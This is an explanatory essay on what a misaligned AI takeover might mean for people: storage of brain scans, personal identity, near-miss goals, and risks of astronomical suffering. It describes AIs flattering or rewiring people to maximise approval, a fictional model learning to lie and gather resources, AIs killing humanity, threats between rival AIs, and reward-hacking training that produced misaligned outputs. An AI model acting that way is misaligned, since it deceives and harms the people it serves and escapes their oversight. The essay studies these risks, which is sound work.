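*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates how much data it would take to specify a human brain at different levels of detail. Most of the experts at the Oxford workshop behind the report thought an emulation would need one of three levels. The simplest records each neuron's connections and firing, the next adds the electrical state of small compartments within each cell, and the most detailed adds the concentrations of chemicals in those compartments. For the middle level, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ compartments with ten one-byte variables each, which makes 10¹⁶ bytes, or 10,000 terabytes, per brain. Storing eight billion brains at that level would take 8 × 10²⁵ bytes.

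DNA is one of the densest storage media that people have tried. Organick, Chen and colleagues, in *Probing the Physical Limits of Reliable DNA Data Retrieval*, recovered files from synthetic DNA at a density of about 17 exabytes, or 1.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes, per gram. At that density, records of everyone alive would weigh

(8 × 10²⁵) / (1.7 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁶ grams,

or 4.7 tonnes, which one lorry could carry.

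The table shows how the weight changes with the level of detail and the storage density. The lowest density, 215 petabytes per gram, comes from an earlier experiment described in Columbia Engineering's *Is DNA the Next Hard Drive?* The highest, 455 exabytes per gram, is the theoretical limit given in The Christian Science Monitor's *To make better computers, researchers turn to molecular biology*.

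| Detail recorded | Bytes per brain | Tonnes at 215 petabytes per gram | Tonnes at 17 exabytes per gram | Tonnes at 455 exabytes per gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections and firing | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 300 | 3.8 | 0.14 |
| Electrical state as well | 10¹⁶ | 370 | 4.7 | 0.18 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10¹⁸ | 37,000 | 470 | 18 |
| Complete microscope image | 10²¹ | 37 million | 470,000 | 18,000 |

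An AI that scanned someone's brain could probably discard the complete image. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a scan at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 10²¹ bytes, but that the useful information about the brain's structure would take up only a few petabytes. But an AI that did not know which details make someone who they are might keep the complete image to be safe.

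Scanning is much harder than storage. The same essay estimates that scanning one brain would take one microscope about 16,000 years and cost about $4 billion at today's prices. To scan everyone in a month at that speed, an AI would need more than a quadrillion microscopes. It would have to invent a much faster method or preserve the brains and scan them over a longer period. Eight billion brains at about 1.4 kilograms each weigh about 11 million tonnes, a small load for an industry able to enclose the Sun.

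### Records or living bodies

One of Greenblatt's critics assumes that a minimally comfortable life would take about 100 times a person's weight in matter, or 8 tonnes each. For eight billion people that is 64 billion tonnes, about 14 billion times the weight of the DNA. Greenblatt estimates that an AI would lose at most about 1,000 times as much by keeping physical humans alive as by making uploads, and perhaps only the same amount. Both claims can be true because in either case the AI would mainly lose time, not matter.

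Whether an AI that was saving people would keep them alive or store them as records depends on why it was saving them. One commenter argues that any preference strong enough to make an AI save brain scans should also make it keep people alive, especially as people would strongly prefer that. Another replies that this would require a very narrow set of preferences, because an AI willing to spend extra resources on living bodies would probably also care how well people lived, and might conclude that they would be better off as uploads. Greenblatt thinks that an AI could quite naturally respect people's wishes by not uploading anyone who regarded uploading as death, unless it had no better option.

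His reply works for an AI that cares about people, but an AI that wanted people only as goods to trade would keep their bodies alive only if buyers insisted on it. Distant civilisations that wanted to rescue people might insist, whereas a collector might be content with scans. Greenblatt guessed that 60 per cent of his optimism about AIs' motives rests on trade with outsiders and 40 per cent on the AI's own concern for people.

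An AI that kept scans of people to sell would have no reason to run them before the sale. One commenter thinks paused uploads are effectively dead, because the AI is so unlikely to meet anyone who cares about them. Greenblatt agrees that people who are never restarted are dead, but says that running some uploads takes so few resources that any motive should be enough.

The arithmetic supports his claim about resources. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an emulation at the simplest of the three levels of detail would need 10¹⁸ operations a second. A computer doing 10¹¹ operations a second per watt, roughly what good present-day hardware achieves, would use 10 megawatts to run one emulation. That is 100,000 times the power of a human body, but eight billion emulations would use only about two ten-billionths of the Sun's output. At the middle level of detail, they would use about two millionths.

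### Whether the person survives

Even a perfect brain scan would not settle whether the person has survived. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several degrees of success in brain emulation. An emulation of an individual brain would keep most of that person's memories and skills. A better one might convince people who knew the original, and a better one still would have the same kind of conscious experiences. The most demanding standard is that the emulation is a continuation of the original mind, so that it would be rational for the person to care about its future as their own. They note that even an exact physical copy of a brain might not meet this standard, and they do not try to resolve the question.

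Philosophers have defended several views of what makes someone the same person over time. On the bodily view, a person is a living human organism, or in some versions a living brain, and survives only as long as that organism or brain does. On the psychological view, a person survives as long as later memories, intentions and character develop from earlier ones in the right way. Many versions also require that there be only one successor.

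Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined a surgeon transplanting each half of someone's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with the same memories. The original person cannot be identical to both, since they are two people. But if either transplant alone would have counted as survival, it is hard to see how a second success could make the result as bad as death. Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological connection, whether or not the later person is strictly the same one.

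| What the AI keeps | Bodily view | Psychological view | Parfit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan nobody runs | Death | Death | As bad as death |
| A scan somebody runs later | Death | Survival, if there is one copy | About as good as survival |
| A scan the AI runs at once | Death | Survival, if there is one copy | About as good as survival |
| A preserved brain | Survival only if the AI revives the brain itself | Survival if the AI revives or emulates it | About as good as survival if the AI revives or emulates it |
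| An invented human | Death of everyone who lived before | Death of everyone who lived before | As bad as death for them |

David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), gives one argument that people would not survive being uploaded and another that they would. If a machine scanned you without harming you and started an upload in the next room, you would plainly still be where you were, so the upload seems to be somebody else, and killing you would not turn it into you. But if surgeons replaced 1 per cent of your brain with computer parts every month until none of the original was left, you would seem to survive each operation, and therefore all of them, and it is hard to say why doing the same thing faster should kill you.

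Chalmers considered gradual replacement the safest way to upload a person, but he did not settle whether people survive quick, destructive uploading. An AI in a hurry would probably use the quick method, so survival would be uncertain whether the scan was run immediately or later. If the scan is never run, the person does not survive. A preserved brain offers more hope, because the AI could revive it and then replace it gradually.

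Simulating an invented human is the clearest failure to preserve anyone, since nothing connects the invented person to anyone who died. That person might still have a real life of their own, and the AI might have made them to study how civilisations build AIs or to test other AIs. The AI could also base its characters on real people's messages, photographs and recordings. Chalmers discusses rebuilding someone from such traces, which falls between scanning a person and inventing one. There is no obvious line between a good reconstruction and a character who merely resembles someone who died.

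### Copies, buyers and long delays

Soares argues that the usual concept of death becomes unclear if an AI sells someone's scan several times, or if the person does not wake until billions of years later, in an alien zoo.

If the psychological view allows only one successor, selling a second copy would undo a person's survival. Someone could wake in a pleasant alien city and be the person who was scanned, then cease to be that person because a buyer in another galaxy had started a duplicate. Nothing in the first copy's life would have changed. Parfit avoids this result, but on his view you would have reason to care about every copy. If 5 per cent of buyers would treat people badly and the AI sold 20 copies to different buyers, the chance that at least one would fall into bad hands would be

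1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

The typical copy would still fare well. Whether someone would want to be scanned depends heavily on how much weight they give to the copies that fare badly.

A long delay makes less difference in theory. If dreamless sleep doesn't end a person, the psychological view gives no reason to think a billion-year pause would, as long as the AI keeps the record intact. But the delay would matter a great deal to the person who woke up, whose friends and family would be there only if the buyer had taken and run their scans too. Sandberg and Bostrom also point out that an upload needs a simulated body and surroundings, and that a merely adequate simulation would probably feel confining. An owner who wanted specimens might not provide a better one.

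### Consent

Greenblatt's test of whether uploading is death depends on consent, which can be hard to judge. One critic describes an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between dying, living in a bare shelter, and becoming uploads with a standard of living 1,000 times higher. Most might choose uploading, but the critic considers this ambiguous consent at best. Greenblatt agrees that such cases are messy but says they make little difference to his estimates.

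Another reader thinks many people would prefer an ordinary death to being uploaded and sold to a zoo, especially if they expected their souls to live on. An AI that had already scanned them could run the scan and ask what they would have wanted, but the upload would know that its own existence depended on that decision, so its approval would be weak evidence that the original would have agreed. On the bodily view, consent could make the AI's act less wrong, but the person would still have died.

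### Whether to call it death

Soares considers these outcomes "exotic enough and death-flavored enough" that a warning about AI need not mention them, though he is happy to acknowledge the possibility when someone raises it. He compares always including the caveat to telling people that a seatbelt will reduce their chance of dying, unless it turns out that nobody can die at all. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he adds that people who believe in an afterlife don't mention it when they warn their friends about lethal dangers.

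Shulman objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If a takeover would not almost certainly kill them, claiming otherwise could frighten them with a falsehood. He compared this to climate activists saying that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone and doubted that people's concerns would be so narrow if they thought about it.

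Shulman's objection to the phrase "everyone dies" is strongest for futures in which people stay alive. He and Greenblatt both think an AI might leave people with decent lives and a small share of its resources, and the phrase would be false of that future. It would be fair if people existed only as scans on a drive that nobody runs, which Greenblatt also counts as death. Another commenter makes a similar distinction, guessing that the average person would be far more alarmed by the stored scans than by a violent coup whose survivors went on living under AI surveillance.

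Greenblatt and Soares still disagree about scans that somebody does run. Greenblatt counts the person as alive if the upload is glad to exist and the original would have been too. Soares expects most ways of reaching that outcome to include a step that most people would call death.

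## Near misses: an AI that preserves the wrong thing

A brain scan at least records a real person. An AI might instead keep living people, or creatures that look like people, and still produce a future that hardly anyone now alive would want. This is a near miss, in which the AI's goals are close to human values but differ in a way that ruins the result. In a near miss, the AI does care about something to do with people. Whether an AI would care about people is a separate question.

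### How a stand-in replaces human welfare

Developers can't reward an AI for making people's lives go well, because they have no direct way to measure it. They reward things they can measure, such as a high rating from a user, a smile or an obedient reply. These can come apart from welfare in four steps:

1. Training strengthens whatever earns a good score, so the AI may come to want the score, or something close to it, for its own sake.
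2. In ordinary conditions this does little harm, because the easiest way to please most people is to help them.
3. A takeover gives the AI options that it never had in training, such as redesigning the people who give the ratings.
4. The AI looks for the option that yields the most of what it wants, and that option may do nothing for people's welfare.

Suppose an AI judges its plans by the approval they win,

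A = w + m,

where *w* is the approval people give because their lives have improved, and *m* is approval that the AI produces directly, with flattery, drugs or surgery. A chatbot can change *m* only a little, so the plans that win the most approval are usually the ones that help people most. After a takeover, the AI could raise *m* as far as it liked. If a point of *w* took ten units of energy and a point of *m* took one (invented figures), the AI would get ten times as much approval by spending everything on *m*. It would then do nothing to improve anyone's life, though its goal would be the same as before.

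*AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, includes a speculative account of how a well-behaved model might go wrong in this way. Developers first successfully train the model to be a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. They then train it on long, difficult tasks, where honesty sometimes gets in the way. Its idea of honesty loosens to allow convenient phrasing, and even lying if a task requires it. It also learns that flattering people and gathering resources are useful. At first it does these things to be a better assistant, but reasoning back to that purpose every time uses computing power, so it gradually comes to value them for their own sake.

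### Pets, contented people, replacements and reserves

An AI that liked having humans around might treat them as people treat dogs. It would feed them, protect them and decide which of them had children. Over many generations it could breed them for whatever traits it liked. People who love dogs find flat faces appealing, and have bred some dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

Soares doubts that even humans would leave weaker creatures as they found them. If he could satisfy the preferences of every fish for $5, he might do it, but not if the money could instead help the fish develop until they learned the meaning of friendship. He expects that people who met a young alien species would also teach it about friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. An AI with the same tendency could set aside a trillionth of its resources for people and spend all of it on something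 that resembled people but that it liked better.

If an AI wanted people to be content, the easiest method might be to alter their brains. Nobody would complain afterwards, so an AI that checked its work by asking people how they felt would conclude that it had succeeded.

An AI might go further and replace people altogether. *Its Favorite Things*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If so, they are probably not the most efficient source of human-like approval either. Suppose an AI could design a creature that needed half as much energy as a person and approved twice as often. It would get four times as much approval for the same energy, so it would have no reason to keep any people. Mink, the book's imaginary chatbot that prefers artificial conversation partners, would have no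 reason to keep them either. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suspects that an AI with some concern for human-like minds would direct it at an idealised version of them. For a language model, this might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text, though he calls this example very speculative.

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* combines replacement with storage. After the AI Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030, robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. By 2035, data centres and laboratories cover the Earth. In some office-like buildings, bioengineered creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", look at readouts all day and excitedly approve of everything. A few hundred thousand wolves still live alongside dogs, but the story has no living humans left. The creatures exist because their approval satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, one of the AIs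 that preceded Consensus-1. The story doesn't name those drives, but a habit of flattering people, which its models might pick up in training, would fit. Agent-4 cares almost nothing about what people prefer, so it wouldn't mind that the creatures have no real judgement.

The office scenes are one guess in a long story, so they are weak evidence about what any real AI would want. But they show that an AI could keep something human-like for reasons unrelated to human welfare.

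An AI might instead have learned that it should leave people in their natural state, and it would then have to decide which state was natural. If it chose life before farming, Earth could support perhaps 10 million people, about one in 800 of those now alive, and roughly half of all children would die before adulthood. India forbids visits to North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have driven off nearly everyone who tried to land, so the policy respects what they evidently want. An AI that used the same policy to keep antibiotics from billions of people would be acting against their wishes.

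### Whether human value is fragile

In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a goal that leaves out even one part of it could lead to a future worth almost nothing. For example, an AI that shared every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, might find the single best experience and replay it forever. He claimed that more than one omission would be this serious, but not that every omission would be.

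In his argument, value is more like a product than a sum. If the value of a future were the sum of ten equal parts, losing one would remove a tenth of the total. If it were the product of ten parts, reducing any of them to zero would make the whole future worthless. Variety seems to be part of a product, because endless repetition spoils everything else. Music seems more like part of a sum, since a world without it could still be good. But a part that the AI ignored might not stay at its present level. If the AI placed no value on freedom, for example, it might watch everyone constantly to make them slightly safer.

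In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, examines the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future intensely optimised for one agent's values will be of little worth to the other. He thinks people have reason to worry about what a superintelligence would do after a takeover, but he would like to see a more rigorous case for fragility.

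One of his doubts is about the usual examples, such as paperclips. These are very different from what people value, so they may make fragility look more plausible than it is. An AI whose idea of helpfulness and honesty was only slightly odd might behave well unless it pursued that idea to an extreme.

A simple model partly supports him. Suppose an AI rates a million options by a stand-in for human welfare, and that the ratings and actual welfare follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.9. The highest-rated option would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on the stand-in and typically about 4.4 above average on welfare, which would be an excellent result. A disaster requires some options that break this pattern, such as a drug that raises approval enormously without improving welfare, and an AI able to redesign brains would have options like that.

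Carlsmith also questions whether a superintelligence would have to optimise so intensely. An AI that spent only a small share of its resources on people could still have more than enough to remake everybody. At Ord's low estimate, a billionth of the cosmic endowment is a trillion stars, or about 125 for each person now alive. How an AI weighs its desires against one another could matter more than how much it spends. If its utility were ln *w* + ln *m*, where *w* is real improvement in people's lives and *m* is manufactured approval, it would spend half its energy on each, however easy it became to manufacture approval.

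If the argument for fragility is right, it should also apply between people, so one person's ideal future, pursued to the limit, might be nearly worthless to a neighbour with slightly different values. Carlsmith doesn't think this refutes the argument, because AIs differ from people far more than people differ from one another. But anyone who finds the conclusion absurd for neighbours needs a reason to accept it for AIs.

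He also does not think that sharing power among many AIs would obviously help. If one wanted paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, they could divide the universe between them and leave nothing of value to people. He has not found a convincing account of how competition between AIs would produce something healthier, as some people hope. If the AIs cared about people in different ways, one of them might care in a way that people liked, but it would still have to persuade the other AIs to let it look after people.

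Yudkowsky has since put less weight on his 2009 argument that human value is fragile. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, another essay by Carlsmith, quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky writes that today's technology is "bad enough that we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". By a close miss he means something like an AI that cared about love, happiness, novelty and honour but not about music and freedom. He expects training to get some parts of an AI's goal roughly right in familiar conditions, but the AI to pursue them in quite different ways once it had more options. Stand-in goals could therefore be dangerous even if human value is much less fragile than he argued.

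### Whether an AI would ask people what they want

An AI that respected people's actual preferences could avoid most of these outcomes by not doing what people refused. Language models learn about refusal, consent and kindness from human writing before developers train them to be assistants. Carlsmith argues that this makes such concepts more likely to shape the models' goals, though a model could understand a concept without being motivated by it. He adds that people who treat a model's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence of danger should also treat good behaviour there as reassuring.

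His strongest point is that such a concept can be less accurate if an AI uses it to rule out actions than if the AI tries to maximise it. An image classifier with a slightly strange idea of a cat can still label nearly every cat photograph correctly, but the strangeness would matter much more if someone asked it for the most cat-like image possible. Honest people usually rule out lies and then choose among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest act. Similarly, an AI with a slightly odd concept of consent could still recognise that people refuse to have their brains rewired. If it tried to maximise the number of wishes it granted, it might create people with very simple wishes.

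The comparison is reassuring only if the AI rules out actions that people don't consent to. Carlsmith's essay is mainly about AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. He accepts that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme intensity would create a world roughly worthless to people. An AI that had taken over would already have ignored humanity's refusal to be ruled, so it would need some reason to respect smaller refusals.

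Soares doubts that asking people would be enough, because they might agree to every step on a path that led somewhere they would never have chosen. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Teenagers with the power to make anything permanent might commit themselves forever to a foolish philosophy. He can see how the example of human kindness might be a reason to expect an AI that grants wishes within a budget, but he is much more sceptical that it is a reason to expect one that does right by people in an intuitively reasonable way.

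Suppose, for illustration, that each year's changes leave someone 99 per cent like the person they were the year before. After 300 years they would be about 5 per cent like the original. By the same calculation, an ordinary life of 80 years would leave them about 45 per cent like the original, so the danger is that the AI would choose which changes to offer, rather than change alone.

Christiano points out that an AI could notice when people hate its help and try something else. This seems to make a killing or a sudden rewiring less likely, but it would protect less against a slow change that nobody objected to until it was complete.

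### Disempowerment, death or something tolerable

Greenblatt's definition of death, which includes drastically changing people without their informed consent, separates some of these cases.

| What the AI does | Are there living humans? | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps people in a comfortable reserve | Yes | Disempowerment |
| Breeds people as pets | Yes, though perhaps not for ever | Disempowerment, and possibly eventual extinction |
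| Rewires people to be content | Yes | Death by Greenblatt's definition, if the change is drastic and they did not consent |
| Replaces people with creatures that approve more | No | Extinction |
| Returns people to life before farming | Yes, perhaps 10 million | Mass death, and disempowerment for the survivors |
| Grants wishes until people are unrecognisable | Possibly | Depends on whether their consent was informed |

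A comfortable reserve for humans is the near miss most likely to be tolerable. Its inhabitants could raise families, argue, invent things and govern themselves within its borders. Many people would prefer that to death, even though humanity would have lost nearly all of its possible futures. How tolerable life there was would depend largely on whether people could refuse what the AI offered, including changes meant to improve them.

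The outcome also depends greatly on whether the AI alters people's minds. If it doesn't, people in even a badly run reserve could still object, and an AI with some regard for their wishes could correct its mistakes. An AI that had made them content would hear no objections and have no reason to reconsider. Some stand-in goals could also lead an AI to keep people in agony, which many would consider worse than extinction.

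## Outcomes worse than extinction

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey in which most seriously ill hospital patients rated being incontinent, bedridden or dependent on a feeding tube as worse than death. They argue that a superintelligence could likewise bring about a fate worse than extinction for a whole civilisation.

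A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far greater than everything people and animals on Earth have suffered so far. The victims need not be human. If an AI kept the eight billion people now alive in agony, most of them would think it worse than extinction, but it might not count as an s-risk because Earth's history already contains an enormous amount of human and animal suffering. An AI could also kill everyone painlessly and later cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk by creating new minds.

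The number of victims could be enormous. If an AI used the Sun's whole output to run brain emulations on hardware like today's, at the simplest level of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom considered, it could run about 4 × 10¹⁹ of them. If one in 100 million suffered severely, there would be about 400 billion victims, more than three times the number of people who have ever lived. Sotala and Gloor distinguish suffering on this scale from outcomes in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones. After a takeover, miserable lives might outnumber happy ones even with few victims, since a misaligned AI might create no happy minds.

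Much of the writing on s-risks comes from people connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity. Its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* separates incidental s-risks, in which suffering is a side effect of pursuing some large goal, from agential ones, in which someone inflicts it on purpose. The table shows five ways a takeover could lead to either kind.

| Route | Who would suffer | What must be true |
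|---|---|---|
| By-product | New minds, and copies of people if the AI runs their scans | Software can suffer, and the AI finds such minds useful and does not care how they feel |
| Threats | Whoever the threatened party cares about, which could include people now alive | Several powerful parties exist, and one of them carries out a threat |
| Near miss | Mostly new minds | The AI wants to create good lives but has a slightly wrong idea of one |
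| Reversed goal | People now alive, their copies and new minds | The AI's goal describes what people value, and an error turns it upside down |
| Learned cruelty | People now alive first, then anyone the AI could create | Training produces a wish to hurt that lasts until the AI has power |

Proponents don't estimate the probability of any single route. Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, but their claim also covers futures in which people cause the suffering without any takeover. They support it by describing plausible routes, which is a much weaker argument than an estimate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 *Model Persona Research Agenda* makes the more cautious claim that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely.

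### Suffering as a by-product

Pain steers animals away from damage, and it is so widespread that it may be one of the simplest ways to guide behaviour. Sotala and Gloor reason that an AI building robots or software agents to work for it might make them capable of pain if that was the most efficient way to control them. They call such workers suffering subroutines.

The workers might not feel any pleasure to offset their suffering. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and resources over time. An AI that wanted workers to do fixed jobs and never become independent might have a use for fear but not for joy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of trillions of artificial minds doing computational labour in terrible conditions because this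 happened to be efficient.

Suffering could also come from an AI's research. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to be conscious, put them through many situations to learn about human psychology, and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including the suffering of wild animals, to estimate its chances of meeting other civilisations.

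These examples don't require hostility, so they could happen even if few AIs would be cruel. A better objection is that minds built for work need not suffer. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would always feel good but feel better when they did well.

Reinforcement learning gives some support to this idea. Suppose a worker on an endless task receives 0 for each good step and −10 for each mistake, and that each step counts for γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is less than 1. Adding 11 to every reward raises the total for every possible way of behaving by the same amount,

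11 / (1 − γ),

so the best way of behaving stays the same. The worker would now receive 11 for a good step and 1 for a mistake. If negative rewards felt bad and positive ones felt good, which nobody knows, it would do the same job without suffering. The trick can fail on tasks that end, because a worker that earned something at every step would have a reason to drag the job out.

An indifferent AI would have no general reason to prefer suffering workers, but it would use them if they were slightly quicker to build. Even an AI that wanted to maximize happiness might use them. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this literally could decide it had no time to design happier workers.

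The number of victims would depend heavily on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If simple programs can suffer, an AI could create enormous numbers of victims without noticing, but there might be few or none if suffering requires an elaborate model of oneself, as some philosophers think.

Shulman has argued that a small amount of benevolence could tip the overall balance towards happiness, because pleasure produced as efficiently as possible could outweigh a great deal of incidental pain. This argument fails, as Sotala and Gloor note, if a single ruler without compassion prevents anyone from producing that pleasure, and a takeover could produce such a ruler.

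### Threats between AIs

If an AI cared about people, its rivals could have a reason to hurt those people. Mia Taylor of the Center writes in *Measurement Research Agenda* that the charity's main concern is the deliberate creation of suffering in conflicts between advanced AIs.

Suppose one AI demands territory from a second AI that cares about suffering, and threatens to create suffering minds if the second AI refuses. The table gives each side's gains and losses in invented units.

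| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target gives in | +10 | −10 |
| The target refuses, and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat | −1 | −30 |

If the threatener can still choose after a refusal, it will back down, because carrying out the threat would leave it worse off. A target that knows this will refuse. If the threatener can visibly commit to carrying out the threat, a target that expects it to follow through will give in and lose 10 rather than 30. No one suffers in either case.

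Threats are carried out when the threatener has bound itself and the target refuses anyway. The target may have bound itself to refuse, or may doubt that the threatener is serious. Making the threat is worthwhile if the threatener thinks the target will give in with a probability *q* such that

10q − (1 − q) > 0,

which means that *q* must be greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Suppose 20 per cent of targets give in, the rest always refuse, and the threatener can't tell them apart. It will threaten all of them and carry out four-fifths of its threats. If creating the victims took only a tenth of a unit instead of one, a 1 per cent chance of success would be enough.

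Rational agents who understand each other well would avoid such an outcome, since both sides prefer no threat to a threat that is carried out. A rational opponent would not threaten a target that had demonstrated a firm policy of refusing. But both sides might bind themselves before either had seen what the other had done. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), produced by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthony DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. This would help them keep agreements, but also let them carry out threats they would otherwise have abandoned.

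A single AI with no rivals would have nobody on Earth to threaten, so threats to harm people would require that power stay divided or that the AI deal with civilisations elsewhere. An AI's slight goodwill towards people could then endanger them as well as protect them. An AI willing to use up to a billionth of the cosmic endowment to keep people alive might give up as many as a trillion stars to prevent harm to them, and a rival could threaten them to get those stars.

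Greenblatt writes in his Redwood Research notes that threats are one reason someone might take an interest in a powerless group of humans, and that this would probably be worse for them than death. He estimates a chance of about 8 per cent that AIs would kill many people because they specifically wanted to do that or something equivalent. But that figure covers every motive of this kind, and he doesn't estimate how often suffering would result.

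### An AI that is almost right

A near miss in alignment can produce suffering, as well as the contented but distorted lives that an AI might create by pursuing approval. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, argues on his website Reducing Suffering that an almost aligned AI could cause much more suffering than one whose goal was to make paperclips. The paperclip AI would have little reason to fill the universe with creatures like us, but the almost aligned AI might do so on purpose.

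In one example, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains that suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The AI isn't trying to cause suffering, so each mind would suffer far less than it would under an AI that was trying to. But the AI would build such minds across all the galaxies it could reach.

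An AI that cares about more kinds of creature could produce a worse outcome. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so, on a crude count, an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power it would need for one human. If a cow's suffering matters more than 1/28 as much as a person's, a universe of unhappy cows would be worse than one of unhappy people. Persuading developers to make an AI care about animals could therefore backfire if they got the rest of its values slightly wrong.

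Kindness can cause similar harm among people. Some Buddhists release captive birds as an act of mercy, so hunters trap birds they would otherwise leave alone, sell them for release, and wait to catch them again.

An AI could also learn human values too faithfully, including the bad ones. Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to such views might value propriety over preventing pain. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns more broadly that an AI aligned with society's present values could preserve our moral blind spots permanently.

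Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at rates of 0 and 100 per cent and peaks somewhere in between. If nobody did alignment research, AIs would want things unrelated to human values, and if the research succeeded perfectly, they would want the right things. The risk of a near miss is highest somewhere between these extremes, but nobody knows which side of the peak we are on.

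He is also unsure that near misses are worse overall. An AI that was almost right might at least avoid the worst agonies, whereas a paperclip AI would simulate torture if this helped it make paperclips. Near misses are also less likely if Yudkowsky is right to doubt that present methods could get an AI so close to human values. Greenblatt thinks that if training left an AI with odd preferences about humans, the future might be somewhat worse than an empty universe, but probably far better than one in which the AI set out to maximise suffering.

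### A reversed goal

Suppose developers wrote a complete measure of human values, V, into an AI, and a single error then changed V to −V. The AI would seek whatever people most want to avoid. Tomasik calls this SignFlip and describes it as a toy example that he hopes is unrealistic. Possible safeguards include software that corrects stray memory errors and separate teams that check each other's work.

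Mistakes of this kind do happen, though. Before the 2016 US presidential election, hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's campaign. Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, meant to call the email "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate". This did more harm than a nonsensical reply would have, because the hackers got into Podesta's account.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar mistake at OpenAI. The researchers were using people's ratings to train a language model to write more positive text. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people rated worst.

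A bug reversed the sign of the model's reward, which would usually have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty meant to keep the model close to ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit writing, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested that letting any rater halt the training could have prevented it.

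The incident shows that competent engineers can miss a sign error that leaves a system working smoothly towards the opposite of its purpose. It is much weaker evidence for an s-risk, because the effect was obvious to anyone who read the output and the model had no power. To cause a catastrophe, the error would have to occur late, or the AI would have to behave well until it had taken over. The goals of today's models are also spread through billions of learned numbers, so a finished model has no single sign to reverse.

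Even a very small chance that an AI's goal is reversed could matter, as Tomasik shows with a simple calculation. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering. Teaching an AI to minimise suffering could then remove at most that millionth, but if the goal were reversed, the AI could produce the maximum. If the chance of a reversal is greater than about one in a million, the attempt does more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and it ignores milder outcomes and anything besides suffering that people value.

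### Cruelty learned in training

Training could also make an AI want suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's persona agenda covers sadism, spite and a desire to punish, all of which have led powerful humans to cause great suffering. It describes a model's character as a persona, a group of traits that tend to go together, so training that strengthens one trait may bring out the others, as perhaps happened to the models that learned to write insecure code.

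Other studies on the charity's list of research found similar effects with milder training. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless tasks in which the example answers exploited flaws in the marking. The model then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Another 2025 study trained GPT-4.1 only to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture, and 15.9 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

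Malicious talk of this kind doesn't show that a model would want suffering for its own sake. The Center also acknowledges in its agenda that its account of personas fits training on instructions better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a kind of training that could shape a superintelligence more.

The strongest argument against expecting deliberate cruelty is that few goals would lead an AI to it. Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), points out that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in ways that merely kill us. To keep people in torment, an AI has to want something specific about them. Learned cruelty and reversed goals are therefore much less likely than an AI killing us out of indifference. The argument is weaker if developers train AIs on human writing, because the AIs' goals are then not chosen at random and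 the writing describes cruelty in detail. It also doesn't apply to suffering that an AI causes as a by-product of pursuing other goals.

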